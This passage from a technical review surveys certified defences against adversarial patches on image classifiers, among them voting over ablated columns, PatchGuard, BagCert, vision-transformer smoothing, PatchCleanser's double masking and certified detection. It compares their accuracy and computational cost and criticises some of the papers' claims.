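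If the receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, a patch of width m can reach at most

⌈(m + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. For BagNet with r = 17 and s = 8, a 32-by-32 patch reaches 6 by 6 features out of 26 by 26, or about 5%. That alone is not enough for a guarantee, since one enormous value can outweigh all the others in an average. Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert limit the influence of such values in different ways.

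**Clipped BagNet** passes each feature's score u for a class through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), which keeps it between −1 and 1. An attacked feature can therefore score a wrong class no higher than 1 and the right class no lower than −1. If the patch reaches k features, the image is safe when the remaining features favour the right class by more than 2k. The defence is weakened because ordinary features rarely reach these extremes. A feature that scores 30 for the right class and 0 for a rival adds only about 1.2 to the lead, while an attacker can make it subtract 2.

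*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) removes suspicious features. It first sets negative scores to zero. Then, for each class, it finds the block of features that contributes most to that class, where a block is as large as the region a patch can affect. It deletes that block and adds up the remaining scores, then predicts the class with the highest total.

Suppose each of six features in a row gives "dog" 5 points and "cat" 1 point, and a patch can change two neighbouring features. For each class, PatchGuard masks the two neighbouring features with the highest total. If an attacker writes 1,000 for "cat" into two features, the mask deletes both and leaves "cat" with 4 points. Smaller values do not help, because the mask always deletes at least as many points as the patch contains, so "cat" can never keep more than the 4 points it had outside the patch. The best attack on "dog"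 is to set two of its features to zero. The mask then deletes two more, leaving "dog" with 10 of its 30 points. PatchGuard certifies the prediction if, at every patch position, the lowest score an attacker can force on the true class is still higher than the highest score any other class can reach.

The drawback of masking is that the true class can lose two blocks, one to the attacker and one to the mask. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, masking lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 95.5% to 95.0%. PatchGuard certified 86.7% of these images against patches covering 2% of the image.

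PatchGuard's results depend on training as well as masking. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet with the strongest block of evidence for the true class deleted, to prepare it for the certificate. Without that step, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 26.0% to 13.3%, about the same as column smoothing.

**BagCert.** Metzen and Yatsura turn every local score into a 0 or a 1, so that each feature votes, and apply the position-by-position rule to the votes. They also train the network directly for a large lead. A lead of L certifies an image under the simple rule if the patch exposes fewer than L/2 features. If the number exposed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to R, the chance that an image with a non-negative lead goes uncertified is

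1 − min(L, 2R) / (2R)

Training minimizes a version of this expression, which falls as the lead grows and stops falling once the lead reaches 2R. The step from score to vote has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

On CIFAR-10, BagCert certified all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 788 seconds for block smoothing and 28 for column smoothing. Under the simple rule, its accuracy was nearly the same as block smoothing's, despite the very different network and training, so its accuracy advantage over block smoothing comes mainly from its better way of counting votes. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was only 46%, according to a comparison in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022).

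The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5-by-5 patch | ImageNet, patch of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing | 57.6% (83.8%) | 13.9% (44.6%) |
| Clipped BagNet | 9.3% (84.2%) | 7.1% (49.5%) |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 47.3% (83.9%) | 26.0% (54.6%) |
| PatchGuard with columns | 57.7% (84.6%) | 15.7% (43.6%) |
| BagCert | 60% (86%) | 22.9% (46%) |

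BagNet does badly on CIFAR-10 because the images are small. Xiang and colleagues enlarged them sixfold to 192 by 192 pixels, so a 17-pixel receptive field covers less than 3 by 3 original pixels. Applying robust masking to the scores from columns avoids this problem but barely improves on Levine and Feizi's published figure for plain voting.

### Patch size and patch shape

PatchGuard's 6-by-6 mask is just large enough for a 32-pixel patch. A 33-pixel patch can reach seven features in each direction, so some of its influence may fall outside the mask, and the proof fails. This is why Salman, Jain and colleagues call PatchGuard's guarantees brittle in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. For the version built for 2% patches, they list a certified accuracy of 26.0% at that size and 0% at 3%. Voting avoids this problem because it uses the patch size only to check the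 vote lead, while PatchGuard needs it to classify the image.

Xiang and colleagues suggest choosing a generous mask, and they provide a sharper analysis for patches smaller than the mask. This works well on ImageNette, where a mask built for 4.5% patches gave 86.0% certified accuracy against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a mask of the right size. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, where a mask built for 8-by-8 patches reduced certified accuracy against 2-by-2 patches from 63.8% to 52.8%. The certificate still fails for patches larger than the mask, and Xiang and colleagues say that a defence without a mask-size parameter may be preferable.

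BagCert comes closer to that. A single network with a 7-by-7 receptive field performed nearly as well as the best setting for every square patch size Metzen and Yatsura tested on CIFAR-10. It still certified a useful share of images against 10-by-10 patches.

They also objected that column smoothing's certificate depends on the width of the patch. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high has about the same area as a 5-by-5 square, but it overlaps 27 of the 32 columns when each column is 4 pixels wide. No lead in the vote is large enough to guarantee the prediction against that many changed votes, so certified accuracy falls to almost zero. BagCert certified at least 40% of images for every 24-pixel shape that they tried. An attacker who can choose the shape of a sticker has no reason to prefer a square, so results for square patches overstate how well column methods defend against such an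 attacker.

### Vision transformers as base classifiers

The remaining improvement changes the network and keeps the vote the same. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that represents the square's content and position. Its attention layers then pass information between every pair of tokens.

This design suits ablated images for two reasons. First, the procedure can drop any token whose square is completely hidden without losing information, because the remaining tokens still carry their positions. A convolutional network has to process the hidden area too. Second, attention connects distant parts of the visible column from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network combines them only gradually.

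An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 tokens, arranged in 14 columns of 14. A visible column 19 pixels wide touches two or three token columns, so only 28 or 42 tokens remain. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, while that for the other main layers grows linearly. Those other layers account for most of the computation at this size, so the total falls roughly in proportion to the width of the visible column.

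Salman and colleagues kept the simple vote rule and compared networks of similar size. They call the classifier with a vision transformer as its base a smoothed vision transformer, or smoothed ViT. ViT-S has 22 million parameters, ResNet-50 has 26 million, and ViT-B has 86 million. The certified figures are for 32-by-32 pixel patches on ImageNet, and the times are for 1,024 images.

| Base classifier and column width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds |
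|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 19 pixels | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S, 19 pixels | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, 37 pixels | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels, every tenth column | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no certificate | 76.1% | none | 0.67 |

ViT-S has a certified accuracy 13 percentage points higher than ResNet-50's and runs more than ten times as fast, but about half of the accuracy gap came from a column width that suited the ResNet poorly. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested the ResNet on columns 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, 6 points below the transformer's. They also found that the ResNet overfits badly to ablated images unless training stops early. Early stopping partly explains why their ResNet does better than the original 13.9%.

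Wider columns also do less harm on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where they quickly destroy certificates. Widening them from 19 to 37 pixels raises the required lead from 100 to 136 of the 224 votes, but ViT-B's certified accuracy hardly changes, presumably because better votes make up for the stricter requirement. Its clean accuracy comes within 3 points of an ordinary ResNet-50's.

#### Using fewer columns

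The fastest version in the table uses only every tenth column, which leaves about 22 votes instead of 224. If the retained columns start at least s pixels apart, a patch exposes at most

⌈(m + b − 1) / s⌉

of them, where b is the column width. (Salman and colleagues print a formula without b in their appendix, but their measurements fit this one.) A 32-pixel patch then exposes five columns and the winner needs a lead of ten.

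Because of the rounding, a smaller patch may be no easier to certify. A patch covering 1% of the image is 23 pixels wide and exposes five columns, the same number as the 2% patch, so certified accuracy is 36.9% for both. With all 224 columns, certified accuracy against the smaller patch would be 43.8%. Using every tenth column makes ViT-B about ten times faster than using all of them, but lowers certified accuracy against the 2% patch by 1.4 points. ViT-B is then still about five times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50.

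These certificates are still weak against wide patches. A strip 64 pixels wide and 16 high has the same area as the 32-by-32 square but overlaps 82 of the 224 columns of width 19, so the winning class needs a lead of 164 votes instead of 100. No certificate is possible against a strip 128 pixels wide and 8 high. Blocks would work equally well against wide and tall patches. Voting over every block takes a lot of computation on ImageNet even when the transformer drops hidden tokens, but spacing the blocks out as well makes it practical. With blocks 75 pixels wide and spaced 10 pixels apart, ViT-S takes 2.8 times as long as an ordinary ResNet-50. Even with the best settings that Salman and colleagues found, blocks certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images than columns did against square patches.

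#### Training the transformer to fill in the picture

Chen and colleagues developed a similar defence, ECViT, and concentrated on how to train the transformer. Besides classifying an image, the network has to reconstruct parts that the procedure has hidden. Rebuilding a whole photograph from a thin band is too hard to learn at once, so the training has three stages:

1. The network sees about 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
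2. It sees a band covering 30% and reconstructs a surrounding area of 60%.
3. It sees only the narrow band used for voting and reconstructs the surrounding 30%.

The targets are another trained network's descriptions of the hidden squares, computed from the full image. Training on them is meant to teach the classifier what usually surrounds a given strip, which should help it identify the object.

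ECViT also processes several bands in one run by restricting each token's attention to its own band. Six 37-pixel-wide bands fit side by side, so Chen and colleagues calculate that the number of runs falls from 224 to about 37. The vote count remains valid because no band receives information from another.

On ImageNet, the ViT-B version reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy against 2% patches, which is 5.4 and 3.5 points higher than the smoothed ViT-B with the same column width. The ViT-S version had almost 3 points higher clean accuracy than the smoothed ViT-S, but its certified accuracy was 1 point lower (29.7% compared with 30.7%). The two groups trained their networks differently, so small gaps are weak evidence that one method is better.

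Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments better isolate the effect of training. For 4-by-4 patches, their method raised the certified accuracy of ViT-B from 70.8% to 76.4%. ViT-S gained more, rising from 51.8% to 65.1%, but Salman and colleagues had already reached 63.8% with an ordinary ViT-S, which suggests that Chen and colleagues' baseline was weak. Both groups also list PatchGuard and column smoothing results under 4-by-4 patches, although Xiang and colleagues had reported them for 5-by-5 patches. Both groups' advantage over those methods on CIFAR-10 is therefore smaller than it looks.

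### Certifying a short list of labels

Even ECViT leaves more than half of the ImageNet images without a certificate. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) defines a weaker certificate for voting methods that return the k most popular labels. It guarantees that the correct label stays among those k under any permitted patch. The paper's motivation is that single-label certified accuracy may be inherently low for some tasks.

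PatchGuard's certified accuracy is much higher when the correct label only has to appear in a short list. Against 2% patches on ImageNet, it was 26.0% for one label, 43.8% for a list of two and 52.9% for a list of five. The large increase from one to two suggests that in many failures, only one wrong label can outrank the correct one. A short list is useful if a person or another program makes the final choice, but it doesn't help a system that must act on one label. For a single label, PatchCleanser's masking reached 62.1% certified accuracy against patches of the same relative size, with 83.9% clean accuracy, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025).

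## Covering the patch with masks

PatchCleanser, the masking defence that certified 62.1% of ImageNet images, hides one square of the image and gives the classifier the rest. With only a small square missing, an ordinary network can usually still recognize the object. Voting over ablated images is harder for the base classifier, because it gets only a small part of the image at a time, such as a strip. Since the patch could be anywhere, PatchCleanser has to try squares all over the image and then choose among the resulting labels.

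### Choosing the masks

A mask is a square of pixels that the defence sets to zero before it runs the network. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) requires a covering mask set, which means that at least one mask in the set must hide the whole patch wherever the patch is placed. Using a mask at every possible position would meet this requirement, but a 24-by-24 mask has about 40,000 possible positions on a 224-by-224 image. Larger masks can be spaced further apart, so fewer are needed.

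How far apart follows from the assumed patch size. Consider a single row of pixels. A mask of width w that starts at pixel a hides any patch of width m that starts between a and a + w − m. The next mask must therefore start at a + w − m + 1 at the latest. If s is the spacing between masks, this means

w ≥ m + s − 1

On a row of n pixels, a patch has n − m + 1 possible starting points, and each mask takes care of s of them. To get by with g masks, PatchCleanser sets

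s = ⌈(n − m + 1) / g⌉ and w = m + s − 1

and places the last mask flush with the edge of the image. For a 2-pixel patch on a row of 6 pixels, masks of width 2 need five positions, while masks of width 3 need only three, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3.

The same calculation applies separately to each direction of a two-dimensional image. Xiang and colleagues use six positions per direction by default, which gives 36 masks. For a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 image, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 by 64 pixels, so a mask hides about 8% of the image.

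### Two rounds of masking

Perhaps only one of the 36 masks hides the patch completely. A majority vote over the masked copies would then be useless, because the attacker could control the other 35. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to find the copy that deserves trust:

1. Apply each mask on its own and run the base classifier on all 36 copies. If every copy gets the same label, return it.
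2. Otherwise, call the most frequent label the majority label. Every mask that produced some other label is a dissenter.
3. Take a dissenter, leave its mask in place, and add each mask of the set in turn as a second mask. If all the doubly masked copies get the dissenter's label, return that label. If not, reject this dissenter and try the next.
4. If every dissenter fails, return the majority label.

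Suppose the picture shows a dog, and a patch makes the network answer "cat" for 34 of the 36 masks. One of the remaining masks hides the patch, and the network answers "dog". The other misses the patch, and the network answers "fox" because the attacker planned for that copy too. PatchCleanser then adds second masks to both copies. In the "dog" copy, they only cover more of an unaltered dog photo, so the label stays "dog". In the "fox" copy, one of them hides the patch and the label changes to "dog", so "fox" fails the test.

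The certificate requires what Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. The base classifier must return the true label y for the clean image under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. If the mask set is covering and this condition holds, PatchCleanser returns y for every image an attacker can make by adding one patch of the assumed size.

To prove this, suppose the attacker has added a patch, and let C be a mask that hides it. With C in place, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, whatever second mask one adds. The base classifier therefore returns y for every copy that includes C. The algorithm can return an answer at three points:

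- After a unanimous first round. The copy masked by C has label y, so the unanimous label is y.
- After accepting a dissenter. One of the second masks was C, and that copy has label y. Since all the copies agree with the dissenter, its label is also y.
- After rejecting every dissenter. If the majority label were wrong, C would be a dissenter with label y. All its doubly masked copies would have label y too, so the algorithm would have accepted it. The majority label must therefore be y.

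The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so the base classifier can be any image classifier. The proof also uses no probabilities. The masks form a fixed grid, and checking the certificate means checking every pair of masks.

The condition refers to the clean image and its true label, so it mainly serves to measure the defence on a test set. A user who receives an unlabeled image can still check whether all its doubly masked copies get the same label. If they do, the theorem applies with that label in place of y, and the defence must give the clean original the same label. But if a patch changes the label under even one pair of masks, the image gets no certificate.

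### Counting the work

With 36 masks there are 36 single maskings and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, so checking a certificate takes 666 runs of the network. Classifying an image usually takes far fewer. It takes 36 runs if all the first-round predictions agree, and each prediction that differs from the majority adds at most 35 more.

Xiang and colleagues timed the defenses on ImageNet, running one image at a time on one graphics processor. With a ViT-B vision transformer as the base classifier, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, about 40 times as long as the undefended network. Column smoothing took 4,740 milliseconds. Two methods that need only one run were faster: BagCert took about 14 milliseconds and the BagNet version of PatchGuard took about 44.

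Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask has to be larger. With two positions per direction, the four masks are each 128 pixels wide, and two of them in opposite corners hide 63% of the image. The time falls to 79 milliseconds and clean accuracy drops only from 83.8% to 82.7%, but certified accuracy drops from 62.2% to 44.3%. That is still higher than any of the voting methods described earlier achieved against patches of this size.

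An attacker can also try to slow the defender down by provoking many dissenters, which pushes the number of runs towards 666. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant, challenger masking, that limits the number of runs. It picks one masked copy as the provisional winner and a copy with a different label as the challenger, then applies both masks together. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger becomes the provisional winner. Otherwise, it drops out. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so the variant never needs more than 36 + 35 = 71 runs. Under two-mask correctness, a mask that hides the patch can never lose a comparison, so the certificate is the same. However, the variant has lower clean accuracy, because a wrong label needs to win only a few comparisons instead of surviving all the second masks.

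### Accuracy compared with voting

The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. ECViT uses a ViT-B to vote over columns, so it is the closest match to PatchCleanser's ViT-B version.

| Method | ImageNet, patch of 2% | CIFAR-10, 5-by-5 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing | 13.9% (44.6%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 26.0% (54.6%) | 47.3% (83.9%) |
| BagCert | 22.9% (46%) | 60% (86%) |
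| ECViT with ViT-B | 41.7% (78.6%) | no result |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet-50 | 53.0% (81.6%) | 78.8% (97.8%) |
| PatchCleanser with ViT-B | 62.1% (83.9%) | 89.1% (98.7%) |

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy is within one percentage point of the undefended networks'. It certifies 20 percentage points more of the images than ECViT does, although their clean accuracies differ by only 5 points. This is probably because PatchCleanser's two masks leave at least 84% of the image visible, while each of ECViT's votes comes from a narrow band.

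The gap on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. PatchCleanser enlarges the images to 224 by 224 pixels and fine-tunes networks pretrained on ImageNet, whereas column smoothing and BagCert work on the original 32-by-32 images. Some of the improvement of nearly 30 points over BagCert must come from the better networks, although being able to use them is itself an advantage of masking.

Certification fails when two masks can hide what identifies the object, so certified accuracy is generally higher for large objects than for small ones. It also varies greatly between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the images of Appenzellers (a Swiss dog breed) and screens. Both of these classes closely resemble others among the thousand, so hiding a few details may be enough to change the label.

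Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with patches optimized at ten random positions. The undefended network classified none of the attacked images correctly, while PatchCleanser classified 69.9% correctly and had certificates for 63.6%. The attack targeted the undefended network, so one designed for PatchCleanser might lower its accuracy closer to 63.6%.

### Larger patches, other shapes and several patches

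The masks have to be chosen before the attack, and the guarantee fails if the patch is larger than assumed. With 64-pixel masks spaced 33 pixels apart, a 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 extends one pixel beyond each of the two nearest masks. The proof requires a mask C that covers the whole patch, and here there is none. PatchGuard has the same weakness.

Overestimating the patch size is the safe choice. The masks get larger, but there are still 36 of them, so the work does not increase. Two-mask correctness depends only on the mask set, so a defence built for 64-by-64 patches certifies exactly the same images against 32-by-32 patches. Xiang and colleagues report 46.1% certified accuracy for the 64-by-64 setting and 62.1% for the 32-by-32 one, so assuming four times the true area lowers certified accuracy by 16 points. Clean accuracy falls only slightly. For a defence against 112-by-112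 patches, which cover a quarter of the image, it is still above 80%, though certified accuracy is 20.5%.

A patch of known area but unknown shape calls for several kinds of masks. Xiang and colleagues consider every rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224-by-224 image, or 501 pixels. This includes thousands of shapes, from squares to lines one pixel high. They show that six rectangles are enough to contain them all, with heights and widths of

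5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5

A patch between 13 and 23 pixels high, for instance, can be at most 38 pixels wide (501/13, rounded down), so it fits inside the 23-by-38 rectangle. The same reasoning covers the other possible heights. The defence then builds a covering mask set for each of the six rectangles and runs the usual algorithm on all the masks together.

If each rectangle gets six mask positions per direction (the two rectangles that span the image need only one along their length), there are 156 masks, and checking every pair takes 12,246 runs instead of 666. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only squares of the same area. Clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.4% compared with 84.2%. With more masks, a wrong dissenting prediction must pass more second-round tests, so it is less likely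 to replace the correct label.

Several patches require several masks at once. Against K patches, the mask set has to contain every combination of K masks, and the certificate requires the correct label under every combination of 2K. For two patches and 36 positions, that means all ways of placing up to four masks:

36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,711 runs

This takes a hundred times as much computation as handling one patch. Certified accuracy also falls because four masks hide more of the image. The table shows results on 500 images per dataset.

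| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One square patch of 2% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two square patches of 1% each | 45.8% | 76.6% |

The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases, but the defender loses 17 points on ImageNet and 15 on CIFAR-10 when those pixels are split between two places.

### Training for masked images

PatchCleanser works with an ordinary network, but it certifies more images if the network is trained on masked ones. Xiang and colleagues fine-tune theirs with Cutout, a standard technique that blanks out squares of the training images, using two 128-by-128-pixel squares at random positions in each image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8% and the ViT's from 77.5% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, the ViT gained less than 3 percentage points. The fine-tuning doesn't affect the proof, since it changes only how often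 two-mask correctness holds.

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, noticed that networks trained with Cutout, which masks random squares, still misclassified some doubly masked images in which enough of the object was visible. Random squares are rarely the most harmful masks, so the researchers train on the masks that cause the highest classification loss. Finding the worst pair among 36 masks would take 666 runs per training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, takes 71 runs because it finds the worst single mask first and then the worst partner for it.

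A further shortcut combines two mask sets. The search first tries nine masks of 100 by 100 pixels, then only the four smaller masks that together cover the worst of the nine. Repeating this for the second mask brings the total to 26 runs and produces one difficult training image for each mask size.

For 3% patches on ImageNet, this training raised a ViT-B's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%. With only nine masks, it rose from 52.5% to 57.7%, nearly the accuracy that the larger mask set gave without this training. A certificate with nine masks takes 45 runs of the model.

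#### Traffic signs

Without such training, a network can hardly be certified on some images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normal training, a small convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 1.7% and a ResNet-50 had 4.8%, although both labeled more than 97% of clean images correctly without the defence.

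Masks cause errors mainly when they cover the symbol in the middle of the sign. The small network's error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border of the image, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks. A certificate requires all 666 answers to be correct, so a wrong answer at one mask position is enough to lose it. None of the 651 speed-limit signs got a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

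Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images hidden by random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks. For half of the pairs, they drew one mask from the middle of the grid. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for the ResNet-50, while clean accuracy with the defence running fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively. The central masks must have left some useful detail visible, since no training could recover digits that were completely hidden.

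The new training also improved accuracy under actual attacks. Against patches optimized for each image, PatchCleanser slightly lowered the normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6%. With the new training, the defended network's accuracy was 85.7%.

These results come from 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and a single training run per setting. The random choice of images could by itself shift a figure of 60% by about 2 points either way, and the variation between training runs is unknown. The attacks targeted the undefended networks, and all the patches were digital, not printed.

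A bigger problem is that Saxena and colleagues trained their baseline without Cutout, the random square masks that PatchCleanser normally uses in training, so the experiment does not show whether their own masks train a network better. Cutout may well have closed much of the gap. Xiang and colleagues found that it alone raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3% on photographs of house numbers, where a central digit also determines the class.

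### Can one round be enough?

CertMask, which Lyu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tries to avoid the second round. Its masks overlap so that every possible patch position lies under at least k of them, where k is usually six. If the image contains a patch, k of the masked copies should be free of it. The base classifier labels every copy once. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree, it returns a label that occurs exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none.

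For 2% patches on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy with a ViT-B, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser. This would be a large advance if the certificates were valid, but the published proofs do not establish that they are. The four theorems state when a mask covers a patch, how many masks complete coverage requires, and how close one of the two mask layouts comes to the minimum, but none shows that the decision rule returns the correct label.

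The rule can fail. In the ImageNet setting just described, the formula for the mask layout gives 1,176 masks. Suppose exactly six of them hide the whole patch, and the network labels those six copies "dog", which is correct. If it also labels one more copy "dog" and the other 1,169 "cat", then "dog" has seven votes. No label has exactly six, so CertMask returns "cat". This could easily happen because the masks are only 5 to 8 pixels apart. Many of them hide all but a thin edge of the patch, and the network may well label those copies correctly.

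Lyu and colleagues do not state the test for certifying an image, but their results suggest it is whether the classifier correctly labels every copy of the clean image with a single mask applied. Certified accuracy falls from 78.6% to 74.0% as k rises from 1 to 6, as expected if more masks mean more chances for an error. Repeating the same masks six times gives the same 78.6% as using them once.

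Passing a test with single masks cannot guarantee the correct label, whatever decision rule the defence uses. The same picture could have come from two originals, a dog with a patch in the left corner or a cat with a patch in the right corner, and both originals may pass the test. The defence can give only one answer for the picture, so it must be wrong about one of them. Two-mask correctness rules this out because masking both corners makes the two originals identical, and the classifier cannot label the result both "dog" and "cat".

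Single masks are enough for a defence that only has to detect an attack. Xiang and colleagues tested such a defence with PatchCleanser's masks and reached up to 74.3% on ImageNet, close to CertMask's 75.5%. CertMask's 13.4-point lead over PatchCleanser may therefore reflect an easier test. Until someone proves a guarantee for CertMask's rule, its figures should not be compared with PatchCleanser's.

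The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful, and Lyu and colleagues report no running times to support it. CertMask's runs grow in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But CertMask's 1,176 single maskings are more than the 666 runs PatchCleanser needs for a certificate, and far more than the 36 it needs for most clean images. For the smallest CIFAR-10 patch, which is 14 pixels wide after enlargement, they list a 16-pixel mask. With that mask size, their formula gives 75,264 masks.

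### Masking inside the network

PatchCURE reduces the computation by applying the masks at a later stage of the network instead of to the image. Xiang and colleagues split the network in two. The first part has small receptive fields and runs only once, producing a grid of features. The double-masking algorithm then hides blocks of these features, and only the second part, which can combine information from the whole image, runs again for each mask.

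Because the receptive fields are small, the patch affects only a local block of features, and the formula for PatchGuard's features gives the block's size. If the features have receptive fields of 16 pixels and lie 16 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most three of them in each direction. A set of masks that covers every 3-by-3 block of features then serves the same purpose as the masks on the image, and the same proof applies.

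If the second part accounts for a tenth of the network's computation, running it under 36 masks takes as much computation as 3.6 ordinary runs. The first part adds 0.9, for a total of 4.5 instead of 36. Splitting the network later saves more computation but restricts more layers to small image regions, which lowers both clean and certified accuracy. If the split comes before the first layer, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser.

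The fastest versions of PatchCURE use a vision transformer with restricted attention for the first part and little more than a weighted sum for the second. They run at about the speed of an undefended transformer. Xiang and colleagues report gains of 16 to 23 percentage points in clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier defences of similar speed. Of the slower defences in their comparison, only PatchCleanser certifies more images. Versions of PatchCURE with an earlier split close that gap but need more computation.

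## Certified detection, and tasks with several outputs

The voting and masking defences described so far always return a label, so their certificates must guarantee that the label is correct, which is called certified recovery. A defence that can also raise an alarm can have a weaker guarantee, called certified detection, that any attack that changes the label sets off the alarm.

In formal terms, a detection defence consists of a classifier f and an alarm rule w. It certifies a clean image x with true label y if, for every image x′ that an attacker can make by adding one patch,

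f(x′) ≠ y implies that w(x′) raises the alarm

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a picture of a dog to get the answer "cat". With a recovery certificate, the defence returns "dog" whatever the patch contains. With a detection certificate, it either returns "dog" or raises an alarm.

Most detection defences use some version of an agreement rule. They take a covering set of masks, such as PatchCleanser's 36, and raise the alarm if any masked copy of the image gets a different label from the unmasked image. A clean image has a certificate if every masked copy of it gets the true label. The certificate holds because at least one mask in the set hides the attacker's patch. Under that mask, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, so the masked copy gets the true label. If the unmasked attacked image gets any other label, the two labels differ and the defence raises the alarm.

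Detection is easier to certify than recovery because the defence doesn't have to identify which masked copy gives the correct label. The agreement rule requires correct predictions on 36 masked copies, compared with 666 for PatchCleanser, and each copy has about 8% of the image masked, compared with up to 16%.

### What the alarms cost

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tested the agreement rule on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image. Their base classifier was a masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. It labeled 82.5% of the clean images correctly, and 69.3% of all clean images were both correctly labeled and certified. The rule raised a false alarm on 16.0% of the correctly labeled images.

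If the network labels a clean image correctly, disagreement among the masked copies both triggers a false alarm and rules out a certificate. That alarm does not protect the image, because an attacker can try to design a patch that makes all the copies agree on a wrong label. Attacks with 32-by-32 patches achieved this for almost all of the ImageNet images whose masked copies had disagreed, and for more than a quarter of such traffic-sign images. A better proof for the same rule could therefore certify few additional ImageNet images.

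When the alarm sounds, the system has no reliable label and needs a fallback, such as a human inspector. An attacker can trigger this fallback at will, because a patch that changes the label of a single masked copy sets off the alarm, and the certificate does not rule this out.

The detection defence that Xiang and colleagues tested with PatchCleanser's masks reached 74.3% only at its best setting. At a clean accuracy of around 84%, it certified about 60% of ImageNet images. PatchCleanser certifies about as many at that clean accuracy and never abstains. Most of detection's apparent advantage in this comparison therefore came from accepting lower clean accuracy.

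### From Minority Reports to vision transformers

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) introduced the first detection defence of this kind in *Minority Reports Defense*. The defence slides a grey square over the image one pixel at a time and records the network's prediction at each position. For a 5-by-5 patch on a 28-by-28 MNIST image, the square is 7 by 7 pixels, which gives a 22-by-22 grid of predictions.

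The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so several neighbouring positions hide the patch completely. Away from the image border, there are nine of them, in a 3-by-3 block of the grid. The attacker cannot influence those nine predictions. The defence uses them as follows:

1. Look at every 3-by-3 block of the grid. If all nine predictions agree, the block votes for that label. Otherwise, it abstains.
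2. If all the votes are for one label, return it.
3. If two labels have votes, raise the alarm.

If an attacker changes most of the predictions in the grid to "cat", one block of predictions will still be "dog", provided the network recognizes the dog with the patch area hidden. The defence is named after this small group of predictions that differ from the rest. Requiring nine predictions to agree also prevents a few stray errors on a clean image from causing a false alarm.

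The full version is more tolerant. It discards the lowest of the network's nine confidence scores for a label in each block, and the block votes for that label if the average of the rest reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks go undetected.

The drawback is the amount of computation, since even a small MNIST image needs 484 runs of the network. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeats an estimate from the ScaleCert paper that processing ImageNet this way would take almost a month.

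PatchGuard++, which Xiang and colleagues developed from PatchGuard, saves computation by masking features inside the network instead of pixels. It also adds a confidence threshold τ to the agreement rule, so a masked prediction that disagrees with the unmasked one triggers the alarm only if its confidence is above τ. A certificate therefore requires every masked prediction to be correct and have confidence above τ, which ensures that the prediction with the patch hidden is confident enough to trigger the alarm.

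ScaleCert reduces the computation with a form of network compression. Zhou and colleagues do not count its guarantee as deterministic, because the ScaleCert paper shows that an attacker can still break the scheme. Its certified accuracy is therefore not a proven limit, unlike that of the other methods.

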